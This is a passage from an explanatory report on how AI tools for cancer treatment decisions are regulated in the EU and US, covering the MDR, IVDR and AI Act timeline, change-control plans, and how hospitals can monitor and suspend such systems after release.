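European law has no similar exemption for software whose reasoning doctors can review. Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat individual patients. It then comes under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) or, if it works mainly on data from samples such as biopsies, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR).

Under the MDR, software that informs treatment decisions is in the highest risk class if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs and shows its sources could therefore be exempt in the United States but in the highest risk class in Europe. Makers of devices in that class normally have to conduct clinical investigations, and an independent *notified body* checks the evidence.

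Under the IVDR, test makers must show that the marker is linked to the condition, that the test measures it accurately, and that the result is clinically meaningful in the intended patients. Aldea and colleagues put new AI biomarkers in the IVDR's highest class, D, citing rules 1 and 2. This looks like a mistake, because those rules cover transmissible infections and blood grouping, while rule 3 puts cancer tests and companion diagnostics (tests needed to use a particular drug safely and effectively) in class C.

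The EU's AI Act will add requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes most AI devices that need a notified body. Makers will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and use data that sufficiently represent the people the system is meant for. The data requirement goes further on subgroups than the FDA's recommendations, but people could disagree about what counts as "sufficiently" representative.

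The timetable changed in 2026:

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the member states agreed to keep them in, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* |
| July 2026 | The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) |
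| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

The last two dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The date for devices was previously 2 August 2027. Until then, the MDR and IVDR apply as before. Orrick adds that the Omnibus widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which could help hospitals that want to compare results by ethnicity.

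The rules may change again. Taylor Wessing expects a pending revision of the MDR and IVDR to settle how they fit with the AI Act (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos*, 2026). A developer planning a launch in 2028 should check the outcome.

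### An authorised test and a general chatbot

Suppose a man with intermediate-risk prostate cancer is deciding whether to add hormone therapy to his radiotherapy. His doctor could order a test that a regulator has authorised for this decision, or describe the case to a general chatbot. Both might recommend radiotherapy alone.

| | Authorised test | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined patients and a defined use | No medical purpose, unless the supplier claims one |
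| Evidence a regulator has reviewed | The maker's studies for that use | None for this decision |
| Input | Specified slides and clinical variables | Whatever the doctor types |
| Same case entered twice | Normally the same result | Possibly different advice |
| Updates | New review, or a plan agreed in advance | Whenever the supplier chooses |
| Serious errors | The maker must investigate and report them | The hospital may be the only one looking |

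Nobody has locked the chatbot to one version and measured its advice against the outcomes of a randomised trial, so the doctor can't know how much confidence to place in it. It may summarise the guidelines well, and it could be right more often than a poor test. Confidence in the authorised test is justified only for its authorised use.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal obligations. This could apply to a hospital that builds a chatbot into its tumour board software, so the hospital should get legal advice before 2028.

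### Change-control plans

A regulator authorises a particular version of a device, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. This discourages companies from fixing problems. The FDA's answer is a *predetermined change control plan*, which it reviews together with the original product. The company can then make the changes in the plan without asking again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

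1. A description of each change the company intends to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing it, including the data, the measures and the scores it must reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and how the company will control the risks.

Artera announced in 2025 that the authorisation for ArteraAI Prostate included a plan for adding new slide scanners. Such a plan might require the company to scan 300 slides on both the old and new scanners, and to release the update only if at least 97% of the slides get the same result on both, with at least 94% agreement at every hospital. If the update fails this test, the company can't lower the thresholds and try again under the same plan.

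The changes have to be specific enough to test in advance, and they cannot alter the product's intended use. "Replace the language model with the supplier's next one" would be hard to include in a plan, because nobody yet knows how the next one will behave. Adding a new cancer would normally need a new submission. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not trigger a new assessment.

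A plan should also protect patients for whom the updated system performs worse. Aldea and colleagues recommend that developers at least compare an updated biomarker with the previous version on past data, to confirm that overall performance improves. If a new version corrects 70 errors in 1,000 cases but introduces 40 new ones, it passes this check with a gain of three percentage points. Specialists should still read the 40 cases before release, because they may all come from one tumour type.

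### Checking a system after release

Aldea and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring, with alerts when performance falls, the data change or bias emerges. A hospital could do it as follows:

1. **Log every case.** Save the recommendation, the exact model version, the prompt and any reference documents. Record the doctor's plan before the advice appears, then the treatment the patient received.
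2. **Review the advice for danger.** Specialists should read every recommendation that doctors rejected and a random sample of those they accepted. Reading only the rejected ones would miss the errors nobody noticed.
3. **Track outcomes by subgroup.** Record severe side effects as they happen, response at a fixed date such as week 16, and survival when it becomes available. Count the patients in each subgroup who never got a recommendation.
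4. **Watch the inputs.** A new scanner, laboratory or style of report can upset a model months before the outcomes show it.
5. **Retest when something changes.** Triggers include a drug approval, a new guideline, a model update, or a new group of patients. Replace the reference answers that have gone out of date, and add recent cases.
6. **Decide in advance when to stop.** Name the person who can switch the system off, and make sure doctors can work without it that day.

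A locked model can get worse after release because treatment guidelines change and it doesn't. Suppose a model's data end in mid-2024, before the FDA approved Anna's combination, and it recommends chemotherapy alone for everyone with BRAF V600E, about 10% of people with metastatic colorectal cancer. Once the guidelines change, the model's overall concordance with them might fall from 90% to 81%. That decline could look modest, even though concordance among patients like Anna would fall from 90% to zero.

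### A threshold for withdrawal

Suppose specialists rated 2% of a model's recommendations dangerous in its final test, and the hospital would not accept 6%. The specialists review 100 random cases at a time, and the hospital suspends the system if they rate five or more of the recommendations dangerous.

| True rate of dangerous advice | Chance of suspension after one batch | After two batches |
|---|---|---|
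| 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 6% | 72% | 92% |

This rule would catch a threefold increase fairly quickly, but repeated checks produce false alarms. Over ten batches, a system that was still at 2% would have a 41% chance of suspension. It therefore makes sense to pause the system and investigate when it reaches the threshold, and to withdraw it permanently only if the investigation confirms a fault that nobody can fix. A hospital could also raise the threshold to six, but it would then miss more real failures.

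Small subgroups need a different rule. If a hospital sees 20 patients a year from a subgroup and 6% of the system's recommendations for them are dangerous, the hospital has a 29% chance of seeing no dangerous recommendations that year (0.94²⁰). Hospitals that use the same system can pool their logs. In the meantime, one dangerous recommendation in such a group is enough to start an investigation, and the hospital may already be restricting use in groups that nobody has tested.

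### When the advice changes the data

Monitoring gets harder once doctors act on the recommendations, because the recommendations then affect the outcomes used to judge them. An accurate model can therefore look inaccurate. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40 of 100 patients will relapse without further treatment. Doctors treat all 100, which halves the risk, and 20 relapse. The monitoring software records half as many relapses as the model predicted and raises an alert.

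Retraining on these records could harm patients. If the developer leaves out the treatment, the new version learns that such patients have a 20% risk. It might then advise against treating them, and 40 would relapse.

A bad model can also look right after release. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that frail patients gain nothing from a drug. Half of frail patients received the drug before the model's release, but only one in 50 does afterwards. The untreated patients do badly, which seems to confirm that frail patients have a poor outlook whatever doctors do. The hospital now has almost no treated patients whose outcomes could reveal the mistake. Inverse probability weighting would count each of them as 50 people, compared with two before release.

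Concordance also rises once a tumour board starts reading the model's advice, even if the model is no better. Suppose the model and the board agree on 70% of patients before the board sees the advice. If the board then adopts the advice in half of the cases where it would have disagreed, measured concordance rises to 85%. A later model trained on the board's decisions would learn some of the first model's mistakes as correct answers.

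Recording the doctor's plan before the advice appears solves much of the concordance problem, although doctors may gradually start to choose the treatments the model tends to recommend. The developer's outcome data need to include the treatment each patient received and whether the doctor saw the advice. Some hospitals in a network could also run the system for a period without showing doctors its advice, which would provide comparison patients whose care it had not influenced.

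Randomisation is the most reliable remedy, and it can continue after release when two treatments are acceptable. If patients like Anna agreed to be randomly assigned to FOLFOX or FOLFIRI, the hospital would keep getting outcomes from patients whose treatment neither the model nor the doctors had chosen.
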